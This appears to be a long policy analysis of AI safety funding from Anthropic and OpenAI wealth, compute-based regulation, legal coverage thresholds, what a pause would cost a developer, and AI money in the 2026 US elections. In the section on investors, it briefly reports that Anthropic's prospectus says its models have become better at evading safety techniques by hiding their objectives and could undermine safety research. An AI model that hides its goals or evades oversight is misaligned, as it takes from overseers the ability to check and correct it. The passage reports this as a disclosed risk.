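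Anthropic's safety policy says that its outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, led work on the policy's latest version. He has written that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profits that might do these reviews. A non-profit could formally meet the policy's condition and still get most of its budget from people whose wealth depends on Anthropic.

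Employees who donate may also have some power over the company. Mowshowitz describes a class of Anthropic shares that gives employees votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A large donor to an evaluator may therefore be an employee, a shareholder and a voter at the company being evaluated.

Donors can also influence the field without interfering with any grantee, by choosing whom to support. According to Transformer, sales of Anthropic's shares are unlikely to bring much money to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the AI companies. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's US group, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. A funder can also turn down a campaign because it doubts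 the campaign will work, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies.

The rules on charitable giving favour research over politics even when the donor has no preference. The Public Benefit Fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. US charities cannot back election candidates and can do only limited lobbying, and donor-advised funds give mainly to charities. Anthropic's match applies to gifts to charity, so a long-serving employee can turn a $1 gift to a research institute into $4. A political campaign would get only the $1, and the employee would lose the tax deduction. The campaign would have to do more than four times as much good with each dollar to be the better choice.

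One reply to these concerns is that thousands of employees will choose their own causes, and they do not all agree with their employer. Another is that Anthropic has itself paid for advocacy by donating to Public First Action, a policy group, which it describes as a way to draw more attention to the debate about AI policy. The donation shows that AI money does reach politics, but Anthropic supports policies it agrees with, such as tighter export controls on advanced chips, and might not fund a campaign to halt its own work.

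Funders can also put some distance between donors and grantees. A donor can give money to a pooled fund whose staff choose grants without consulting the donor, or let a foundation sell its shares before it makes any grants. When Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit, they gave up their private gain, but part of the conflict of interest remained because the non-profit still has more to give when Anthropic does well.

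The journalism outlet Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and it still published Elmore's accusation. This one example is little evidence of how much such funding restricts criticism, and nobody can count the critical articles that were never written or the critics who never found a funder.

The conflict is harder to avoid because so few donors would provide most of the new money for safety. In PierreChuzeville's central case, Anthropic's seven founders provide 54% of it, and the OpenAI Foundation, which is run by one board, provides the rest. In the most optimistic case, the foundation's share rises to 57%. Policy groups also have reason to want other donors because Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Anthropic's founders.

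### Giving now or later

A donor with money today has to guess what the others will do. Kaufman argued in December 2025 that if a large sum is about to reach the charities you support, your own dollars do more good before it arrives. The argument can be written as a comparison. Giving now is better if

value of a dollar now > R × value of a dollar later

where R is what each dollar grows to if the donor invests it in the meantime.

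Anthropic's recent share prices show that R can be large. In April 2026 the company let employees sell shares at $25.91. An employee who sold $1 million of shares to fund a donation would have had $3.2 million at November's offer price by keeping them. Giving in April was still better if a dollar did more than 3.2 times as much good then as in November. The choice is close because the field's yearly funding roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and a dollar usually does less good in a field with more money.

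The case for giving now looks stronger for 2027. If yearly funding rose from $0.41 billion to $6.84 billion in 2028, an ordinary project would get funded much more easily, and R would have to be around 17 to make up for that. If the new money doesn't arrive because AI shares have crashed, the donor will have avoided losses by selling early. Early donations can also pay to train people so that the field can use later donations.

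Donors also have reasons to wait. In a few years they will know more about which dangers are real and which methods work, and AI systems may do more research per dollar. Most Anthropic employees cannot donate the bulk of their shares before spring anyway. Someone who is ready to give but unsure where can move shares into a donor-advised fund, have the fund sell them, and make grants over two or three years. Selling protects the money from a crash in the share price, though the donor must then resist leaving it in the fund indefinitely.

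### Holding AI shares or selling them

Some donors want to keep AI shares as a hedge. If AI advances quickly, safety research becomes more urgent and the shares rise, so the donor is richest when money is most useful. This strategy is known as mission hedging. Its value depends on how the return on the shares, R, moves with the good that a dollar does, v:

average of (R × v) = average R × average v + covariance of R and v

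The covariance is positive if the shares do well when a dollar is most useful.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and AI shares grow to 1.8 times their value if progress is fast and fall to 0.2 times if it is slow. On average, the shares return the same as cash. If a dollar spent on safety research does 3 units of good in the fast case and 1 in the slow case, then a dollar held in AI shares as a hedge does 2.8 units of good on average, 40% more than the 2 units from a dollar held in cash.

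Suppose instead that every other donor also holds AI shares. In the fast case, the field has more money than it can use, and another dollar does only 0.5 units of good. A dollar in AI shares then does 0.55 units of good on average, compared with 0.75 for a dollar in cash, so the hedge does less good than holding cash. AI safety funding will soon depend on the shares of Anthropic and OpenAI, so most donors are probably closer to this situation than to the first. They can help the field more by holding assets that keep their value when AI shares fall. Mission hedging still makes sense for someone who plans to fund work that the new donors will avoid, since that work may be short of money even in a boom.

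A hedge is also useless if AI kills everyone, since, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would then perform identically. Holding the shares helps only if there is a period when AI is advancing fast and research can still change the outcome.

Some donors also object to AI shares because investors help pay for the race these donors fear. The strength of this objection depends on whether capital is what limits AI companies. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange pays another investor, and the company gets nothing. Buying $10 million of newly issued shares does give the company money, but an extra $1 billion would speed Anthropic up by only about a week, so $10 million would speed it up by less than two hours. Even that overstates the effect, because investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic offered in November, so someone else would have bought these.

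An investment matters much more when a developer is short of capital. The same $10 million would have been 8% of the $124 million that Anthropic raised in 2021, when it had no product and few people wanted to invest. Money could become scarce again later in the decade, starting with the suppliers that borrow to build data centres. Lending to one of those suppliers may already speed up AI more than buying Anthropic's shares does.

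Likewise, a charity that sells a few Anthropic shares in 2026 does not slow the company down. Very large sales could lower the share price, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that this might make it harder to raise money by issuing shares. But the company has perhaps $237 billion available, so it has little need to issue more soon. If capital became the binding constraint, large sales by donors would slow development somewhat, and large purchases would speed it up.

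A foundation that owns AI shares has a conflict of interest, whether or not its money ever helped to build a model, because it stands to lose from bad news about AI companies. For most donors who fund independent scrutiny, it is therefore better to sell their shares as soon as the lock-up and the market allow, which also protects their grantees from a crash.

### Funding what the new donors will not

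Donors without AI wealth will soon supply a smaller part of the field's money, but they can still pay for work that others cannot or will not support. They can back political campaigns and lobbying without giving up a three-for-one match. They can also fund evaluators that want to examine Anthropic or OpenAI but don't want to rely on money from those companies' owners.

A group does not deserve a donation just because it cannot get AI money. Some campaigns have little funding because experienced grantmakers looked at them and expected them to fail. The donor has to ask why others refused. A legal restriction or a conflict of interest is a more encouraging reason than doubts about the plan from several unconnected funders.

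An evaluator can accept some AI money and stay independent. Long-term funding from outside donors can protect most of its freedom to publish, even if it covers less than half the budget. Suppose the evaluator spends $10 million a year and $4 million of that comes from these donors. If an AI donor withdrew in anger over an investigation, the evaluator would have to shrink, but it could keep its most experienced staff and finish the investigation.

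## How high capital requirements can make AI easier to govern

The high cost of frontier AI may make it easier for governments to oversee, because few companies can afford to compete and those that do need data centres too large to hide. Donors can pay people to examine frontier developers, but only a government can force a developer to let them in.

### What chips let a regulator do

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains how a government could use control over compute to govern AI. Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, and a free country cannot ration researchers as it can ration machines. Compute is easier to control because large amounts of it are visible, it can be withheld and measured, and only a few companies make the chips.

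A server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so 50,000 of these chips need about 64 megawatts, even before networking and cooling. A data centre of that size needs permits and a large power supply, and it is usually visible in satellite images. A regulator can therefore list most of the places where a frontier training run could happen. To learn what a particular data centre is doing, the regulator needs reports from the owner, who has to separate AI work from other computing and may reveal customers' secrets. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal that would show an auditor only whether a chip is in use. The auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run.

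Owners can also refuse to let someone use their chips. Nobody can block access to a published algorithm in this way, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Belfield suggests that governments could require developers to accept oversight before gathering enough chips for a frontier training run. Cloud companies would then have to check who their customers are and what they are training. Governments would also have to cooperate, or a developer refused by one country could rent chips in another.

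Measuring computing capacity lets a regulator decide which data centres matter. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 58 days at a data centre with 50,000 chips, if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With 5,000 chips it would take more than a year and a half, so the regulator can probably ignore data centres of that size.

Governments can act at a few points in the supply chain before the chips reach their many buyers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A government with influence over either company can block sales to certain countries, as US export controls do, or have every chip registered, but other governments would need its help.

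Sastry and colleagues rate compute higher than data, algorithms or talent on all four properties. A finished model is much harder to detect or measure than the chips that trained it, so regulators have the most control before and during training. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control over compute to invade people's privacy or concentrate power, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

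The high cost of frontier AI helps regulators by limiting how many organisations try to build it, and its physical size helps by making each attempt visible. If chips became ten times cheaper, many more companies could afford 50,000 of them, but each would still need 64 megawatts to run them.

### Three ways to decide which developers a law covers

A law for frontier developers needs a way to identify them. Lawmakers have used training compute, training spending, and company revenue.

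The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both states also count compute from later training and fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a run in two.

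One advantage of a compute test is that a developer can apply it before training starts. Nobody can reliably tell what a model can do until it exists, and Belfield points out that by then someone may already have stolen it.

New York's RAISE Act originally set thresholds for both compute and spending. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the threshold for models was more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a company counted as a "large developer" if it had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The $5 million figure mattered for distilled models, which the original law also covered.

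New York later replaced its spending test with California's revenue test. In both states, any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is now a frontier developer, and it is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that all frontier developers in California must publish a report on each model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, which *California SB 53* (2025) defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

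A law could also use research spending to determine which developers it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, offers sample wording that covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current year.

Suppose a start-up has raised a lot of money but has few customers. Last year it had $200 million of revenue and spent $1.2 billion on research and development. It has just trained its first large model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $280 million at the same speed and rental price.

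| Test | Threshold | The start-up | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| California and New York, all frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes |
| California and New York, large developers | The same, plus $500 million of revenue | $200 million | No |
| New York's original test | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of compute | $280 million | Yes |
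| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | $1 billion of research and development | $1.2 billion | Yes |

The start-up fails only the revenue test, even though its model may be as dangerous as a large company's. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but it can arrive years after investors have paid for a frontier model. Moonshot AI, for example, was earning well under $500 million a year when it released Kimi K3. Anthropic and OpenAI pass every test by a wide margin, so the choice between tests matters mostly for newcomers and followers.

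Spending thresholds have a different problem, because the price of compute changes. The 30% rise in chip rents in early 2026 would have raised the cost of a $90 million training run to $117 million, above New York's original $100 million threshold.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. Anthropic spends $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes. A large developer that obeys the law probably does so for other reasons, such as its reputation.

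### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should cover large developers as companies and address all of their risky activities, whatever models they build. They think training compute has become a poor indicator of danger.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of at least $100 million. OpenAI improved o1 by having it work longer on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, did better than many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI's guess for the full o1 is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also below the bill's threshold.

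Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or keep training a model while customers use it. Lawmakers would have to decide how much of this compute counts. If states decided differently, the same model could be covered by the law in one state but not another, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay below the legal threshold.

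Some risks do not depend on any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the developer's security. A developer might also have one model that can carry out long plans but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone, and regulators would miss this if the law had them examine each model separately.

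Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A drug company cannot usually make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI developers are more like banks because they constantly change their models and safeguards. Under similar supervision, a covered developer might have to report regularly on any dangerous new abilities it has found, and nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

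Regulating developers whose models show dangerous abilities would be more direct, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, because finding one would bring regulation on them.

A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few large companies. California already counts affiliates' revenue together.

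Companies also have some freedom in deciding which spending to call research, especially when they use the same chips to serve customers. This could determine whether a company near the threshold falls above or below it, though it makes no difference to one that spends many times that amount.

The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend too little to be covered by the rule. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, probably spent well under $1 billion a year, even including staff costs, yet their models compete with those of much larger companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule for the largest developers would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, because new kinds of danger are likely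 to appear at those companies first.

California uses training compute to decide which companies its frontier AI law covers, but the law's duties concern the company as well as its models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that these duties include written governance frameworks and reports of safety incidents.

### What investors, lenders and insurers can demand

A developer that needs more money than private investors will provide may have to sell shares to the public, and US securities law then requires it to disclose what could go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public.

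Some of these disclosures would interest a safety regulator. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". Anthropic also says its models do a growing part of its safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to detect it. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) reports that the company admits new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

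Anthropic had given similar warnings before. But investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company's lawyers have a reason to include anything that might matter. This also makes long lists of risks less informative, because a company protects itself by mentioning every danger it can think of, and readers can't tell from the word "may" how likely each one is.

The law is meant to protect people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus. An attack carried out with Claude matters to investors if it leads to lawsuits, new rules or lost customers. Harm that costs Anthropic nothing could be just as bad for the victims, but the company would have less reason to describe it.

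Disclosing its risks did not make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. Investors received a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and still ordered far more shares than were on offer. The warnings may be more useful to lawmakers and journalists, who can quote the company's own account of its risks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects public companies to reveal more over time because investors keep asking questions.

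Shareholders can ask questions and sell their shares. But because the founders hold most of the votes, a pension fund that wanted Anthropic to slow down would have no more power than one that wanted it to speed up. Shareholders in a public benefit corporation also have a weaker claim to the highest price when the company is sold. According to Gadinis, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties in 2022 by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to consider that.

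The Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed than shareholders to insist on safety, but it has less control than its right to elect a majority of the board suggests. Ortutay reports that the trust alone chooses three of the seven directors and other shareholders choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. Anthropic does not need an independent nominating committee because Nasdaq treats it as a "controlled company", and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. If the trust and the founders disagreed about safety, the trust might be unable to replace most of the board.

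Lenders have more direct power because they can put conditions in a contract. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could increase the risk that Anthropic defaults on its financing agreements. But the conditions reported so far are financial. For example, the interest on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom depends on revenue targets. A lender could also require safety tests, since a disaster might stop Anthropic from repaying the loan, but its incentive to do so is limited because it cannot lose more than it has lent.

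Insurers often inspect what they insure and charge safer customers less. Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose such an incident would cause $1 trillion of harm, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and an insurer covers only the first $1 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, while the public's is about $1 billion. A safety measure that halved the risk would save the insurer $500,000 a year and the public about $500 million. The insurer would therefore have little reason to insist on any measure that cost more than $500,000 a year.

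### Whether a small number of developers can agree more easily

The more companies an agreement needs, the more likely it is that at least one will break it. If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 90% for two companies, 70% for seven and 54% for twelve. In practice, companies watch one another, so one breach makes others more likely, which also favours small groups.

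Belfield thinks international rules could focus on 5 to 10 companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count the same number in the United States alone. Some parts of the industry are more concentrated than others. Dividing 10,000 by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The table applies this to Akimitsu's figures.

| What is measured | Index | Equal-sized equivalents |
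|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models, by developer | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing, by provider | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, by maker | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cobalt refining, by country | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Advanced packaging, by firm | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production, by country | About 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Machines for printing advanced chips, by maker | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Developers and cloud providers both score below the 1,800 mark for a highly concentrated market. The models people use are therefore not controlled by a couple of companies, though the equipment for making chips comes much closer to that. An agreement to track or limit chips would need fewer companies than an agreement among developers. In Belfield's comparison with nuclear technology, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each sensitive item on the international nuclear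 control list has between 6 and 59.

The developer index may overstate how many companies have to agree, because it counts use of models and some widely used developers are not at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic could together cover a large part of frontier work, and OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. That promise required fairly little of them. An agreement to slow down would be harder, because companies a few months behind could catch up unless they joined too.

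American and Chinese companies build almost all of the best models, so two governments could regulate most frontier development. But each side can use the supply chain to hurt the other. The United States and its allies can restrict advanced chips, while China dominates gallium. Akimitsu expects governments to fight over these bottlenecks with export controls and industrial policy. A country that fears losing its supply will try to build its own, and if it succeeds, the bottleneck disappears and can no longer be used for safety.

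### Cheaper training, inference and open weights

A year after the start-up trains its model, better methods might let another company reach the same capability with a third of the compute, about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $93 million at the same rental price. If that company has little revenue and spends $400 million a year on research, it falls below every threshold in the table except the EU's. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have fallen below the EU's threshold too.

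Cheaper chips also bring more companies above a fixed threshold. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that costs $140 million today will cost about $25 million in five years. The law would then cover many more developers while missing more of the models with today's most worrying abilities. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time, which would keep the number of regulated developers manageable but exempt models with older abilities that may still be dangerous.

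Inference also makes a training threshold less effective, as with o1, but large operations are still visible. A company needs a large data centre to run a model for millions of customers, or to run thousands of copies at once for its own use. Regulators could ask data centres to report large inference jobs as well as training runs.

A single running copy of a model is much harder to find. The 64 chips recommended for running Kimi K3 would fit easily inside an ordinary office building. If they used as much power as H100s, they would draw about 80 kilowatts, roughly as much as 70 American homes. Developers may also learn to train one model across many smaller sites, which Belfield and Sastry et al. both name as a threat to their proposals.

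People can use an open-weight model without going through the company that paid to build it. That company may have had to publish a safety framework and test the model, but someone who downloads it can remove the safeguards with a little fine-tuning, and no regulator can then recall the copies. Belfield suggests that governments might eventually require independent tests before a developer releases a high-risk model. After the weights are released, a government can no longer prevent misuse by controlling the developer. The government would also need power over the developer, and California has little power over a company in Beijing whose models Californians can download.

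## How high capital requirements can make AI harder to govern

The spending that makes frontier developers easy to find also gives them reasons to resist a slowdown. They must pay for computing capacity whether or not they use it, and they need money from investors, who prefer to back the leading company. They and their backers can spend heavily on elections. Share prices depend so much on AI that a government may be afraid to restrain the industry.

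### What a pause would cost Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's compute contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, so it would have to keep paying during a pause. Mint's *Explained* describes an agreement under which Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, an average of about $30 million a day, and pay the difference if it uses less. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year, or about $280 million a day, once the suppliers have delivered all the capacity.

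A pause saves a developer little of this money. The developer can keep selling its existing models if it pauses only training, but it also loses revenue if it halts sales. The table compares the two for a 30-day pause at Anthropic, using third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, the $69.8 billion of compute payments due in the year to September 2027, and other costs of about $30 billion a year.

| Over 30 days | No pause | Training paused | All sales halted |
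|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $0 |
| Compute payments | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Other costs | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Change in cash | −$2.7 billion | −$2.7 billion | −$8.2 billion |

The month-long training pause doesn't change that month's accounts, but it reduces later revenue because the next model arrives late. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter, or almost 14% a month. If the pause delayed all of that growth by a month, Anthropic would lose about $0.8 billion of revenue in the first month, and more in later months while the growth lasted. This is a high estimate, since some of the growth comes from models already on sale.

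Anthropic could also recover part of the cost by selling the computing it was not using. It runs all its work on one shared pool of chips, and customers want more computing than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use cost about $1 billion a month. If Anthropic had sold customers a tenth of that computing at the average rate for the period, it would have earned nearly $0.7 billion a month.

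Halting sales is much more expensive, at $8.2 billion a month, but that is still only about 3.5% of the roughly $237 billion Anthropic has available. At that rate the money would last about 2.4 years without sales, or almost two years after allowing for the larger compute payments due from October 2027. Customers would have moved to rivals long before then, and the missing revenue could trigger the higher interest rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom. A developer is more likely to withdraw one dangerous model and let customers go back to an older one, which would cost less.

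The financial effect of a long pause depends on the contract. From early 2027, Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice, so it would pay about $9.3 billion during the notice period and then save $3.1 billion a month. If Amazon counts any shortfall only at the end of the ten years, Anthropic could use less for a month and make up for it later. But the rent on Broadcom's equipment, which averages $88 million a day over the five-year leases, would still be due during a pause.

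Anthropic's suppliers would lose money too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude for a fee. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion instalments that each depend on Anthropic reaching a target for computing capacity. If Anthropic expanded more slowly, it would get this money later.

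### Investors, rivals and a withdrawn pledge

A developer that pauses may also lose its place to a rival. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic links its revenue to new models and considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers disliking several Claude models while OpenAI had an impressive one.

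Falling behind can make it harder to catch up, because a developer with a weaker model earns less and has less to show investors, so it orders fewer chips for its next model. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. Safety research also competes with products for chips. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic said about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July went to safety work.

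The clearest sign of this pressure is Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It replaced that pledge with promises of safety roadmaps, regular risk reports and more outside review. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

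Anthropic's stated reasons concerned its rivals and the design of the policy. It had always been free to revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thought some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the common impression that it had committed to stop even if its rivals did not.

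None of these reasons mentions investors, so the change is only indirect evidence that the need for capital weakens safety pledges. Researchers with no investors might also refuse to stop while a less careful rival continued. But a developer that needs capital takes a greater risk by stopping on its own, because it could lose its funding as well as its influence.

Anthropic has since argued for a coordinated slowdown. R&D World reports that in June, the same week it filed for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

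Investors may be more patient than developers fear. In a prospectus published on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model and warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and help competitors. About three weeks later, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling. By then the delay was over and Anthropic had released a better model, so the sale doesn't show how investors would react to a long pause with no end date. Investors also could not have ordered Anthropic to hurry, because the founders control most of the votes.

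### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also try to influence the rules. In August 2025 a group of them launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates). The network favors light federal regulation over different laws in each state. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta launched its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

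In the table, the amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the rest comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterm elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
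| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Election filings up to 20 October show a smaller total of about $78.5 million for federal candidates, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The larger figures include later spending, and Leading the Future also paid for advertisements in the race for governor of Florida.

These sums are tiny for companies that need billions of dollars for chips. Anthropic spent about $108 million a day on compute in the third quarter, so both networks' entire midterm spending equals a little over one day of its compute spending. The half of Public First's money that came from Anthropic equals about nine hours. Some individual donors also gave very large sums. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million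 and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republicans. These totals probably include their gifts to Leading the Future. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, though he has many interests besides AI.

The fiercest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39% to 35%. Because the side that spent more lost, the result is weak evidence that money decided the race. But other state lawmakers have now seen that writing an AI bill can lead to an $8 million campaign against them.

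Leading the Future won but lost funding as a result. Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The network had already annoyed the White House by hiring a Democratic strategist, which a person familiar with President Trump's thinking called "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

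A high success rate is also weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Some have since disagreed with the network. Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, backed state AI rules after it had spent over $2 million supporting him. Access to lawmakers is still useful to a group that wants to prevent legislation. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, so opponents need to win over only 41 senators or the president.

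### Concentrated wealth and the data-centre backlash

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that AI companies' concentrated wealth and power is the greatest risk AI poses to society. US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres this year. Schneier and Sanders think this is small compared with what the companies hope to gain by taking over the work of whole industries, such as software, law and medicine. They fear that a company earning that much could use its money to override what voters want.

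Schneier and Sanders support opposition to data centres but call it only a starting point, since developers can lose many sites and still build the ones they need most. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted to reject a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town, which has about 3,000 people, and forced a settlement that let them build. Schneier and Sanders would rather tax AI computing, let states regulate AI, fund election campaigns with public money and develop publicly controlled AI.

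Schneier and Sanders also think that OpenAI and Anthropic are fundamentally on the same political side. They say both companies gain when voters argue about catastrophic risks, because the argument makes the companies' products seem powerful. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Public First's spending, which helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the authors of major state AI laws in California and Colorado that impose real duties on developers. Schneier and Sanders have a stronger argument about concentrated power, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Even a company that asks for regulation can use its money to favour the version that suits it.

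In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won the House of Representatives, and dozens of them had campaigned against technology companies. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres, and two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In an earlier CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passed rules, while 32% wanted them to continue.

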